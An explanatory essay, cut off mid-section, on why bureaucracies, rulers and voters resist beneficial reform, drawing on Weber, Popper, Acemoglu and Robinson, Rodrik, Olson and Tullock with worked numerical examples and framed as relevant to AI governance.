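# Why institutions resist correction: bureaucratic inertia, incumbents who protect their power, and the governance of advanced AI

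## What does it mean for an institution to resist correction?

An institution resists correction when it keeps a rule, practice or leader that people inside or outside it can show is failing. This happens in ministries, courts, hospitals, armies and firms. Sociologists took up the subject early in the twentieth century with Max Weber's writings on bureaucracy. Economists came to it by asking why some countries stay poor under rules that hold them back, and political scientists by asking why reforms with wide support fail. Their explanations are also relevant to the companies that build advanced AI and the public bodies that regulate them, because both will make mistakes that somebody has to find and undo.

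Error correction has two parts: finding out that a rule, practice or leader is failing, and then changing it. Either part can fail on its own. A hospital's managers may never notice that one ward loses more patients than it should, or they may know and change nothing. Changing a written rule also doesn't always change what people do. Hodgson (2006) points out in *What Are Institutions?* that a law everyone ignores is not yet a rule, and that officials have to enforce it until people keep it by custom. His examples are speed limits and the smoking bans that many restaurant-goers in continental Europe ignored at the time.

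### Institutions, organisations and incumbents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, the meaning of "institution" is unclear in both ordinary speech and philosophy, while sociologists mostly use the word for complex social forms that reproduce themselves, such as governments, families, universities and legal systems. Hodgson defines institutions more broadly, as systems of established social rules that structure how people deal with one another, which include money, table manners and language. Anyone interested in reform needs a narrower definition: a lasting set of rules, with the bodies that apply them, that shapes what people may do. This includes a country's tax system, with its statutes, its revenue office and the courts that hear appeals, but excludes English grammar, because no official body applies its rules or could repeal them by vote.

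An organisation is a special kind of institution. Hodgson says it also has ways of telling members from non-members, principles that settle who is in charge, and chains of command. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) called institutions the rules of the game and organisations the players, and many readers concluded that an organisation cannot be an institution. When Hodgson wrote to him about this, North replied in 2002 that he treats organisations as players only when he analyses an economy as a whole, and accepted that each has its own players and rules inside. These internal players matter because "the ministry opposed the reform" may mean that the minister opposed it, or the staff union, or one department whose colleagues elsewhere in the ministry had been asking for it for years.

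An incumbent is a person, group, agency or firm whose position depends on the present arrangement. Examples include a ruler, an official whose post exists because the city licenses taxis, a company that owns two hundred of those licences, and a profession whose members alone may sell certain drugs or plead in certain courts. Most people with a job are incumbents in this sense, and the term does not imply bad faith.

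### Bureaucracy

Many incumbents are officials, and the standard account of officials is still Max Weber's, in the chapter *Bureaucracy* of *Economy and Society* (published posthumously; English translation 1968). Weber's officials hold fixed offices, and rules define what each office covers and which orders its holder may give. The offices form a hierarchy in which higher ones supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal from the lower to the higher. Officials record their business in written files. They have specialist training, work full time and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. A superior appoints them, and they draw a fixed salary according to rank. They expect a pension and a career of promotions, and normally keep the post for life, at least in public service.

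Little of this was normal in earlier centuries. In France and England, people bought public offices, including army commissions, and treated the income as their own. Weber's official owns neither the post nor the money that passes through it. Weber also thought the very large capitalist companies of his day were unequalled models of strict bureaucracy. He believed bureaucracy spread because it was technically better than the alternatives (more precise, faster and more continuous) and because it dealt with people by rule and "without regard for persons".

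That praise may surprise readers who know "bureaucracy" mainly as an insult. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) argues that later writers made Weber a scapegoat for hierarchy and red tape because they misread him. He was building an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided construct to compare real organisations against, not describing the German civil service or advising anyone on how to run one.

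The features of bureaucracy that protect the public from favouritism also give officials something to defend. Weber observed that the average official would like promotion to depend on seniority or exam grades, wants a firmer right to his post, and comes to see offices as belonging to people with the right certificates. He considered a fully established bureaucracy one of the hardest social structures to destroy.

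### One delay, three causes

Suppose a town makes residents apply for parking permits in person, on paper, and takes three weeks to issue them. Neighbouring towns issue theirs online in a day. Residents complain and the council promises a review, but two years later the process has not changed.

The head of the permit office may lose something if the change goes through. Her budget and her nine staff depend on how many people come to the counter, so she asks for one more study, and then another. Self-interest is the cause of resistance that most people suspect first.

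But perhaps she has nothing to lose and believes that the service works. Her office records that visitors spend an average of six minutes at the counter, but nobody counts the residents who give up and risk a fine. If she designed the system herself and has defended it at meetings for ten years, she will find that average especially convincing. In this case, she resists correction because she fails to see the error or to admit it.

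In other cases, people see the error but cannot act on it. Everyone in the building may agree that the counter should go, but a by-law requires a signature in ink, only the full council can amend the by-law, the council's lawyers want the county's consent first, and the software contract has three years left.

A resident who writes in gets the same letter saying the matter is under review, whatever is causing the delay. But the remedies for each cause have almost nothing in common. If the office is delaying to protect its nine jobs, promising the staff equal posts elsewhere might end the delay, but it would do nothing about the by-law. Better figures would help an office that had misread its own service, but a manager who is guarding nine jobs probably knows the figures already. A new by-law would help only if people wanted to use it.

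The older literature supports each cause. On interest, North held that people with the bargaining power to make new formal rules usually make them to suit themselves. He also thought that people act on incomplete information and mistaken mental models, that they get too little feedback to correct them, and that a monopolist has less reason to learn than a firm with rivals. On inability, Weber called the single official "only a small cog" in a mechanism that normally only the very top can start or stop. North also argued that the parts of an institutional framework depend on one another, which makes change overwhelmingly gradual.

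Real cases mix the three causes. In Weber's account, officials' instinct to keep their power merges with their idea of the public good, so they may fail to see precisely what would threaten their power if they saw it. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because we can ask of any delay which one, if removed, would end it.

### When the person in charge knows less

That question is hard to answer from outside because the people who could order a correction usually know less than the people who would carry it out. Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and someone who performs it the agent. For example, when a mechanic says a repair needs four days, the car's owner cannot tell whether the job is hard, the mechanic is slow, or he has taken on too much other work. Ministers are in the same position with their departments, shareholders with managers, and voters with ministers.

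Weber wrote that the political master is always "a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a monarch, a parliament or a people with the right to hold referendums. Officials widen this gap in knowledge by keeping what they know secret. Secrecy has a good reason in some fields, such as diplomacy and military planning, but Weber thought that purely functional arguments could not justify it elsewhere. He also thought that officials defended few things as fanatically as secrecy.

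A principal can send in auditors, but if they rarely catch false claims, deterrence requires large penalties. Suppose an agency's managers gain *g* by claiming that a two-month job takes twelve months, and an auditor has probability *p* of finding out. For managers who care only about gain and loss, the false claim is worth making unless the penalty is at least *g*/*p*. If auditors catch one such claim in ten, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain. Auditors who depend on the agency's own files will catch fewer, so the penalty must be even larger, but life tenure rules out large penalties. Many officials tell the truth for other reasons, such as professional pride, but the minister cannot tell which officials those are.

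Voters are worse placed than ministers. As North notes, a single vote hardly ever decides anything, so a voter has little reason to study the issues. Politicians offer promises in exchange for votes, but such a bargain is far harder to enforce than a commercial contract.

### Popper's test

People who cannot judge a policy in advance can still dismiss the government that made it after living with the results. The philosopher Karl Popper based his theory of democracy on this. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, argued that political thinkers should ask how to set up a state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence", instead of asking who should rule, as thinkers from Plato to Marx had done. A political system meets this test if it has a working procedure for removing bad rulers, and the simplest is a majority vote that removes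 the government.

Popper argued for voting because of the damage that a ruler who can't be removed can do. He did not claim that the majority is usually right. He pointed out that the Athenians already knew a popular vote could go badly wrong, and that they admitted as much by practising ostracism, which sent a man into exile as a precaution and without a trial. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, this defence of democracy stems largely from his view of scientific method. He thought scientists make progress by exposing their theories to refutation, and an election exposes a government to something similar.

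Popper saw some of the gaps in this test, including that a majority might vote for a dictatorship. Most constitutions guard against this by requiring two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes for such a change, but he noted that this safeguard does not fit the idea that the majority's will is the ultimate source of power. He argued instead that no majority, however large, should be able to abandon the rule that governments are removable. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* notes that his definition also gives no guidance when the people who lose power are the ones who believe in democracy.

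Procedure matters too. Popper argued that under proportional representation, a party that has just lost votes can stay in office by forming a coalition with a small party, so the voters dismiss nobody. He therefore preferred two-party systems and thought that defeated parties in them examined their own ideas more seriously. This part of the argument is much easier to dispute than the test itself, because it depends on how parties behave in practice and the essay supports it with general impressions of Britain and the United States.

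As a test of error correction in general, the criterion's most serious gap is that it covers only the people at the top. Elections remove ministers but leave civil servants in place, and Popper himself doubted whether anyone could hold civil servants to account. The criterion also doesn't test how quickly errors are fixed. A country may change its government every four years and still keep a faulty parking by-law for forty years. Kuypers, in a newsletter essay on the criterion, observes that decisions can be entirely free of violence and still be slow, wasteful or ill informed.

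### Self-protection or honest disagreement

People often oppose a reform because they disagree with it, not because they are incumbents with something to hide. If North is right that people work from partial information and that feedback is weak, two honest and well-informed people can look at the same proposal and expect opposite results. Motives are even harder to judge when the opponent is an expert. An official who knows more than the minister is hard to check, but that same knowledge makes the official the person most likely to have spotted a real flaw in the plan.

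Historical examples tend to make readers suspicious of institutions that resist change, because writers mostly choose cases in which the reformer proved right. To illustrate how a society's tolerance for new ideas affects the growth of knowledge, North refers to a long list of creative individuals "from Galileo to Darwin". Nobody keeps a list of the people whose schemes met resistance and deserved it. Suppose that a medical board considers 100 new treatments over a century, of which 10 work and 90 do not, and that it turns down 5 of the good ones and 85 of the bad. If only the 5 good ones become famous, readers will think the board a disaster, even though 85 of its 90 refusals, about 94%, were correct. The board did reject half of the treatments that worked, which is a serious fault, but nobody can weigh that fault without knowing about the other 85 refusals. A fair study would select all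 the proposals put to an institution in a given period before checking how they turned out.

Two tests can help distinguish self-protection from disagreement in a single case. The first is to ask people who have the same knowledge but nothing to lose, such as retired staff or those who run permit offices in other towns, whether they share the objection. If they do, self-interest is a weaker explanation, although people with the same training may share a blind spot. The second is to offer to compensate the objectors for what they would lose. If they drop an objection about public safety once their pay is guaranteed, it was probably not about safety. If they persist, they may mean it, or they may not trust the guarantee.

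It also helps to ask opponents, before a trial begins, which result would change their minds. Opponents who name one and keep to it are behaving like people with a real disagreement, but if they meet each good result with a new objection, they are not, or at least the burden of proof has shifted to them. Investigators can also check whether an agency applies the same standard to every reform. Its managers may demand ten years of data for a reform that would shrink it and none for one that would enlarge it. Internal memos sometimes settle the matter when the reasons in them differ from the public ones. Following Weber's distinction about secrecy, investigators can also check whether officials have published the figures behind their objection. Officials who believe the objection normally have reason to publish them, unless they can point to a rival or an enemy who would profit from the figures.

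None of this shows whether the reform is a good idea. Weber thought that officials' interest in power always decides doubtful cases, but he also held that every official act has a reason that can be debated, and someone still has to examine that reason. The head of the permit office may mainly want to keep her nine staff, and may also be right that many of the town's older residents would never manage the online form.

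## Why would rulers block a change that makes their country richer?

Unlike the head of a permit office, a ruler has a great deal to gain from economic growth, because he can tax it. Yet many rulers have kept out better technology and better laws. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded the economics prize to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, it credited them with helping to explain why poor countries don't simply copy what rich ones have done.

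Two of these laureates, Acemoglu and Robinson, had studied a narrower version of the question about twenty years earlier. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they argue that a ruler may refuse a change that would enrich him because it would also make him easier to remove. They call this the political replacement effect, after the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new profits partly replace those he already earns.

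### The ruler's decision

Each round of the model begins with a ruler who can adopt or refuse a change. The change, such as a new machine, a railway or a better legal system, costs nothing to introduce and raises the country's output. Chance then determines the cost of replacing him, which can be negative because a country may gain by removing an incompetent ruler. The citizens see this cost and decide whether to replace him. If they do, the new ruler makes his own decision about the change. He always adopts it, because he cannot be replaced until the next round and will have more to tax. Finally, whoever is in power sets the tax rate, and a ruler who has been replaced gets nothing from then on.

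Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the ruler knows exactly what the change would do and can make it, so in their model only self-interest can explain a refusal.

The model explains why rulers block such a change by assuming that it makes them easier to replace. Without that assumption, no ruler in the model would block change, because citizens are less likely to remove a ruler who has made them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in the revised version published in the *American Political Science Review*, give several reasons why the assumption might hold. New industries may enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, who can spend the money on contesting power. Change also makes a ruler's knowledge of his enemies out of date. If he has 12,000 soldiers and knows that only three of his ten provinces are rebellious, he can post 4,000 soldiers in each of the three. Once factories and railways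 have moved people around, he no longer knows where trouble will start and has to spread the soldiers over all ten provinces, at 1,200 each. Finally, a ruler in office has already shown that he can survive under present conditions, but that is little evidence that he could survive under new ones.

### Why nobody can buy the ruler out

If a change increases total income, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. Economists associate this reasoning with the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce the bargain will carry out any change that makes the total larger. Suppose a king takes 20 a year from a country that produces 100, leaving his subjects 80. Railways would raise output to 110 but would probably lead to his overthrow. His successors could promise him a pension of 22 a year, more than he collected as king, and everyone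 else would still have 88.

The king would be foolish to accept, because he has to give up power first and collect the pension later from people who by then control the army, the treasury and the courts. They would gain by keeping the 22, and no higher authority could make them pay. He could insist on keeping his own army as security, but then he would not have given up power. Paying him in advance fails too, because he might take the money and still forbid the railways, and a later government could confiscate his savings. A town council can guarantee nine clerks equal posts elsewhere because a court will enforce their contracts. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that no such guarantee exists for rulers who have already lost power.

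### Which rulers block

Three numbers determine the ruler's choice: α, μ and γ. The change multiplies output by α, so α = 1.1 means 10% more output. The ruler's advantage over a challenger is μ after the change and γμ without it, so γ measures how far the change erodes his advantage.

The cost of replacing him, as a share of output, falls anywhere within half a unit of his advantage with equal probability. Citizens who already have the change remove him only if the cost is below zero. Citizens who don't have it will put up with a cost of up to α − 1, because his successor will bring them that gain. He therefore keeps power with probability ½ + μ if he adopts the change and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he refuses it. Power is also worth α times as much after the change, since he taxes a larger output. He adopts the change when

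αP[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

where P cuts values off at 0 and 1, because a probability can't lie outside that range. The table works this out for a change that raises output by 10% and cuts the ruler's advantage to a third (α = 1.1, γ = 3).

| Advantage μ | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
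| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | blocks |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopts |

A ruler with no advantage adopts the change because his citizens will probably throw him out if he doesn't. At μ = 0.5 nobody can remove him either way, so he adopts it for the extra revenue. He does better by blocking it when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. At μ = 0.2, for example, he is certain to keep power without the change but has a 30% chance of losing everything with it. Ten per cent more revenue doesn't make up for that risk, and he would allow the change only if it raised output by at least about 24%.

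An official who cared only about total output would adopt the change in every row. The model's citizens remove rulers exactly when such an official would, so all the waste comes from rulers refusing the change.

Many rulers also have income that doesn't grow with industry, such as rents from land worked by serfs. Suppose a ruler at μ = 0.45 keeps power with probability 0.95 if he adopts the change and with certainty if he refuses. If he collects only 100 in tax, adopting the change brings him an expected 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 in the next period, so he adopts it. If he also has 200 in land rents, which he would lose along with his throne, adopting brings him an expected 0.95 × 310 = 294.5 and refusing brings him 300, so he refuses. An educated workforce makes rulers less likely to block the change, because it makes the new industries more productive and so raises the tax they can expect. Fixed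 rents matter less as technology improves. Technology improves slowly even under blocking rulers, because some of them fall and their successors adopt the change. A country may eventually reach a level at which even sitting rulers stop blocking, although Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this can take a very long time.

A foreign enemy gives the ruler a reason to adopt the change, because a richer country defends itself better. Suppose an invader would overthrow him with probability 20% if he refuses the change and 12% if he adopts it. The range in which he benefits from blocking then shrinks to between about 0.11 and 0.33. A ruler at 0.35 now adopts the change, but the one at 0.2 still refuses.

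### Railways and revolution

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km. The Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km, and Russia, by far the largest country in Europe, had 501 km. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses these figures as its starting example. Industry followed a similar pattern. On an index of manufacturing output per head where Britain in 1900 is 100, Germany rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, Austria-Hungary from 7 to 32 and Russia from 6 to 20.

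Tsar Nicholas I's finance minister rejected proposals for railway lines because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". The Austrian emperor Francis I refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In the model's terms, both monarchies were powerful enough to block industry but too weak to feel safe from its political effects. Their landed nobles also drew large rents from feudal labour, and a revolutionary government could easily have confiscated the nobles' land.

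The British aristocracy also owned a great deal of land but did not resist industrialization. It controlled the House of Lords, which protected landed interests until after 1906, and it gave up power gradually through the voting reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many aristocrats also had money in trade. In Germany, the Prussian landowners known as Junkers opposed factories in the east during the first half of the nineteenth century because they feared socialism. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, they dropped their opposition once two arrangements had secured their position. These were an upper chamber in which Prussia could block national laws and a pact with heavy industry that later won the Junkers tariffs on grain.

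The United States is their example of a weak elite, and only the working paper discusses it at length. In 1632 Charles I granted Lord Baltimore about ten million acres in Maryland, which Baltimore planned to run as a huge manor. But labour was so scarce that settlers could leave and start their own farms, and the manor never took shape. On the eve of independence, between 50% and 80% of white men in the colonies could vote, compared with 10% to 15% of men in Britain. On this account, politicians who had to win over that many voters could not risk holding industry back.

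Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War of 1853–56. Alexander II built railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. Industry grew, and so did the unrest his father had feared, with a wave of strikes in 1902–03 and a revolution in 1905. Japan's rulers made a similar change after an American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853, but they also strengthened the central state and left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government.

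It is uncertain whether fear of losing power caused all this. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the cases "necessarily speculative", and *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, an article in *Reason* magazine that is sympathetic to the theory, calls the history "somewhat potted". Critics of their later work complain more broadly that the pair interpret cases to suit their theory and underrate other causes of growth.

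Some of the details fit Acemoglu and Robinson's argument badly. They count a single railway line built under Nicholas I, but Russia opened a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 as well as the trunk line to Moscow in 1851, and Nicholas ordered the Moscow line himself over the objections of several ministers. Germany had nearly twelve times as much track as Russia in 1850, before the Junkers had made the pact that is supposed to explain their tolerance of industrialization. In the income estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson print, Austria is ahead of Germany in 1820 and level with it in 1870. They warn that these figures leave out the poorer parts of the empire and so greatly overstate its income, but if the state had severely held back its economy until 1848, even its richest region should have done worse than that.

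A deeper problem is that nobody measured μ. Acemoglu and Robinson judged how secure each elite was when they already knew what it had done. The tsar appointed every minister and no policy went ahead without his consent, yet they rate him less secure than the British lords. The working paper has the same problem with the Ottoman Empire. An older theory blamed the empire's stagnation on elites who were too secure to bother with change. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the chief judge could depose the sultan and that many sultans were deposed or killed. They may well be right, but if formal power is such a poor guide to security, it is easy to conclude that any ruler who blocked a change was insecure.

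The Crimean War can also be read in more than one way. Defeat made staying backward more dangerous, as in the model. It also showed the court how far behind Russia had fallen, so the government may simply have recognised a mistake. And Nicholas had died in 1855, so the policy changed under a new ruler.

### Losing money or losing power

An older explanation blames people who would lose income. Mancur Olson wrote about coalitions that seek a larger share for their members instead of a larger total for everyone. Joel Mokyr described skilled artisans who fought new machines, and Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott modelled monopolists who keep better technology out of their market. Palladium's *Institutional Reforms Built the British Empire* (2022) applies Olson's idea to seventeenth-century England, using the decline of guilds and similar coalitions to help explain why modern growth began there.

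Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that people who stand to lose only income often succeed in blocking new technology. The most famous example is the Luddites, skilled weavers put out of work by machines, who failed. Acemoglu and Robinson also ask why a group strong enough to forbid an invention would not allow it and tax the proceeds. To show when such a group would block it, they imagine a monopolist who also rules the country. Suppose he collects 100 in taxes from citizens while he is in power and earns 20 from his old factory whether or not he stays in power. He can spend 10 to keep out a rival with better machines, or he can let the rival in, lose the factory's profits and collect 30 in tax from the rival for as long as he rules. If his power is secure either way, he makes 130 by letting the rival in and 110 by blocking, so he doesn't block. Now suppose that he keeps power with probability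 0.9 if he blocks and 0.6 if he doesn't. Blocking is then worth 100 on average and letting the rival in only 78. He blocks because of the threat to his power, since letting the rival in would lose him the same factory profits in both cases.

This reasoning holds for someone who controls the whole state, but most groups that resist change have much less power. Taxi owners may be able to persuade a council to refuse new licences, but they cannot tax the new drivers if it grants them. Blocking the change is the only way they can protect their income, so they will fight it whether or not they have a political position to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that limits on taxation could matter, but think a group powerful enough to block a change could usually also lobby for a share of the gains.

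Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical reply concerns British landowners, who stood to lose from industry because it drew workers to the towns, raised wages and in time brought in cheap foreign grain. The landowners kept their political power and did not resist, which this theory predicts and the older explanation does not. But Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that land rents and prices rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and that real rents fell only from the 1870s, so most landowners were still getting richer during the decades when they might have stopped the factories. Their power also brought them little compensation later, since Parliament repealed the protective Corn Laws in 1846 and they failed to get new tariffs in the 1870s. The Junkers, who did get tariffs, are the better example.

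In later work, Olson also argued that development requires many institutions to change together, which is hard to coordinate even when everybody wants it. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that Russia after the Crimean War and Japan under Western pressure reformed quickly once their rulers wanted to. This is good evidence that inability was not what held back these two centralised monarchies, but much weaker evidence about states where power is divided.

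### Tests on recent data

*Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Patti and Navarra, 2012) tests the theory on 102 countries between 1980 and 2005. It measures reform with an economic freedom index from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. The index scores countries out of 10 on matters such as property rights, trade and regulation. The paper measures political competition with the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. Countries at either end of the Polity scale reformed more than those in the middle, and the paper concludes that this strongly supports the theory. Reason reports that countries at higher risk of international violence also reformed more and corrupt ones less, but that education, which ought to encourage reform, showed no strong connection with it.

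Acemoglu and Robinson predicted this pattern, and its shape is unusual enough to count in their favour. But it doesn't show why governments in the middle reform less. Countries with middling scores are often in upheaval, and a government that can barely collect taxes may fail to reform without having decided to block anything. The index also gives higher scores for a smaller state, and not everyone would agree that shrinking the state makes a country richer.

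Reason adds the examples of China and Algeria. China's freedom score rose from 3.74 in 1980 to 6.16 in 2010 while its Polity score stayed at −7, which fits the idea that a secure elite will reform. Algeria, with a Polity score of +2, is the example of an insecure regime. Its freedom score also rose, from 3.82 to 4.88, but that gain of about 1.1 points was smaller than the world average gain of 1.5.

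Saravia (2015), in *Political Regime Stability and Economic Freedom*, used the number of years a regime had lasted as a sign of how secure it was. He compared changes in the same freedom index over five-year periods from 1980 to 2010, allowing for each country's income, growth and starting score. Long-lived democracies and long-lived autocracies both reformed more than young ones. But his sample leaves out countries in the middle of the Polity scale, where, according to the theory, rulers would block reform.

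The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2012) found that faster growth improves a leader's chances of staying in power in the short run. Development tends to bring more democratic government, but only after ten to twenty years, and usually once the leader has left office. A ruler who cares only about his own time in power would then have less to fear from growth than the model assumes, while one who hopes to hand the throne to his son would have more. But growth can happen without disruptive reform. A country that strikes oil, for example, can grow quickly without creating a class of factory owners who want a share of power.

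Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024) found in *Political Life Cycles* that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the more of what remains they hand out as private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption. If long tenure is a sign of security, this counts against the claim that secure rulers welcome beneficial change. It need not contradict Saravia, who measured the regime's age rather than its leader's time in office. In China, the same party ruled from 1980 to 2010, but its top leader changed several times.

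## Why can a reform fail when most people would gain from it?

The rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model block changes their citizens want. But voters and parliaments also reject reforms that would leave most people better off, even when the reforms threaten nobody in office.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

Taiwan and South Korea opened up to foreign trade in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each country an authoritarian government imposed the reform against the wishes of business, and business later became the reform's firmest supporter. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, attribute this reversal to firms' uncertainty before the reform. A large change in prices helps some firms and hurts others, and many cannot tell beforehand whether they will gain or lose.

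Rodrik, in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996), illustrates the argument with 100 voters. A reform would raise the incomes of 51 of them by 5 each and lower those of the other 49 by 1 each, a net gain of 206. If everyone knew their own result, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. If instead 49 voters know they will gain, and the other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, each of the 51 expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, or about −0.76. All 51 therefore vote against the reform, and it fails even though the voters reason correctly, don't mind risk and know exactly what it would do for the country as a whole.

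If a government imposed the same reform, the two lucky voters would find out that they gain from it and join the 49, and a majority would then vote to keep it. But if the voters reject it, nobody finds out who the two are, so the voters will reject it again next time.

Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that most people lose from. Suppose 10 voters know they will gain 5, and the other 90 know only that 20 of them will gain 5 and 70 will lose 1. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.33, so the reform passes unanimously. The 70 losers then find out that they have lost and repeal it. Voters therefore tend to undo this kind of mistake, while the rejection of a reform that would have been popular can last indefinitely. Fernandez and Rodrik call this asymmetry a status quo bias.

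A reform can also fail because voters expect it to be repealed. If retraining for a new industry costs a worker 8 and brings her 5 a year, she gains if the reform lasts two years but loses if it lasts only one. She may therefore vote against a reform that she expects to be temporary, although she would have supported it as a permanent one. Losers can't rely on a promise of compensation either, because the winners will have the majority after the vote and could break it.

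*Resistance to Reform* (Ciccone, 2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper of the same title, shows that uncertainty does not always create a bias against reform, even in their own model of trade, and can turn opponents into supporters. Workers in the model have to pay part of the cost of changing industry before they learn the rest. Suppose moving would earn a worker 10 more over two years but cost her 12 in total. She would have opposed the reform if she had known the full cost in advance. But once she has spent 4 on finding out, moving costs only 8 more, so she moves, and from then on she votes to keep the reform.

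Ciccone also points out that uncertainty can block harmful reforms. If all 100 voters are equally unsure how a reform would affect them, they accept it if and only if it raises total income. They would pass Rodrik's reform unanimously, since each would expect to gain 2.06. That reform fails because 49 voters know how it would affect them and the other 51 don't. Equally unsure voters would also reject a reform that gave 51 people 1 each and cost 49 people 5 each, which a fully informed majority would pass.

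*Social Preferences and Voting on Reform* (Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub, 2014) tested the theory in a Bremen laboratory, mostly on undergraduates. Sixteen groups of five voted on a reform that would give three members 126 points each and take 69 points from each of the other two. Two members knew they would gain. The other three knew that only one of them would, so each could expect to lose 4 points on average. The theory predicted that all 16 groups would reject the reform, but 10 passed it, and 8 of those 10 kept it in a second vote. When other groups voted on the same reform knowing who would gain, 12 of 16 passed it, which is not significantly more. The experimenters found that many people who expected to lose voted yes because they valued the larger total.

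The results fit the other half of the theory better. Eight of 16 groups tried a reform that offered the uncertain members a small expected gain but would leave most of the group worse off, and seven of the eight repealed it. Paetzel and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui in which uncertainty did make reform less likely. In Bremen, an expected loss of 4 points was worth only 16 cents, so voting for the good of the group cost very little. People who might lose their jobs have much more reason to vote in their own interest.

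Real voters also learn more gradually than voters in the model. Van Wijnbergen (2014) treats support for a reform as something that changes during the reform, as people revise their guesses about whether they will gain from it.

A rival explanation is that voters misjudge what a reform would do for the country. *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform*, in the newsletter Bet On It, criticizes Rodrik for refusing on principle to consider this. Rodrik thinks people ought to learn from their mistakes. But his own example, Turkey, had gone through a full boom and bust in every decade since the 1950s, which looks more like evidence for his critics. If they are right, better public information about a reform's total effects would help. It would change nothing in Rodrik's example of the 51 voters, because they already know the totals and need to know how the reform would affect them individually.

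### Why small groups organise better

Each voter gets one vote, however much they stand to gain or lose. If votes were weighted by those stakes, Rodrik's reform would pass easily, because the winners gain 255 and the losers lose 49. Lobbying does give people with more at stake more influence, but only if they manage to organise.

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group whose members each have a lot at stake is more likely to organize than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose a sugar tariff brings ten refiners 1 million a year each and costs 10 million households 2 a year each. If a campaign to keep the tariff costs 300,000, any one refiner would profit by paying for it alone. A household would get cheaper sugar if the tariff were repealed, whether or not it had helped to fight it, and saving 2 a year is hardly worth writing a letter.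 So the refiners lobby and the households don't, even though the households would together gain twice what the refiners would lose from repeal.

Most of the money at stake in a fight over reform moves from one group to another. Rodrik estimates how much income a tariff cut shifts between groups for every unit it adds to total income. The ratio is roughly 1/(*s* × *e* × *t*), where *s* is the share of the product consumed that is imported, *e* measures how strongly imports respond to price, and *t* is the tariff. If *s* is 20%, *e* is 2 and *t* is 50%, the ratio is 5. The government then has to move five pesos between groups to make the country one peso richer, and the people who lose those five pesos will resist.

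In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson extended the argument to whole countries. Groups take time to organise, so a stable democracy accumulates more of them as it ages. Kenworthy, who doubts the theory, summarises its prediction in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?* (2009): regulations, tax breaks and spending increasingly serve these groups, and growth suffers. War and revolution destroy these groups, and Olson used this to explain why Germany and Japan, defeated in 1945, afterwards grew faster than Britain.

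The evidence for this prediction is mixed. *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (Lane and Ersson, 1986) found support for it among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Olson had also tested it on the growth of American states in the 1960s, but *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (Oates and Wallis, 1988) used data from the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly. Younger states also had relatively large governments, which is not what one would expect if interest groups enlarge government over time. Findings on whether stable countries have more interest groups depend heavily on how researchers define stability.

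Germany and Japan are also weaker evidence than they look. Both had factories and cities to rebuild, and countries that have fallen behind often grow quickly while they catch up. Comparing income levels instead of growth rates reduces this problem. The strong version of the theory, that war and revolution bring economic benefits, fails on that comparison.

The sugar refiners' advantage over households doesn't depend on any of this, and it is the better-founded half of Olson's work. But a group's interests don't fully determine what it fights for. Rodrik argues in *When Ideas Trump Interests* that the outcome also depends on people's ideas about what they want to maximise and how the world works. A refiner who believed he could sell abroad might care more about foreign tariffs than about his own country's.

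### People who paid for the privilege

Some of the fiercest opponents of reform make no special profit from the current rules. The economist Gordon Tullock explained this in 1975 with the "transitional gains trap", using the taxi licence as his main example.

Suppose a city gives away 1,000 taxi licences and issues no more as it grows. Fares rise until each licence earns its holder 10,000 a year more than he could make in another job. If investors expect a return of 5%, the licence will sell for 10,000/0.05, or 200,000. The first holder can sell it and retire. The driver who buys it borrows 200,000 and pays 10,000 a year in interest, which leaves him with about what he could make in another job.

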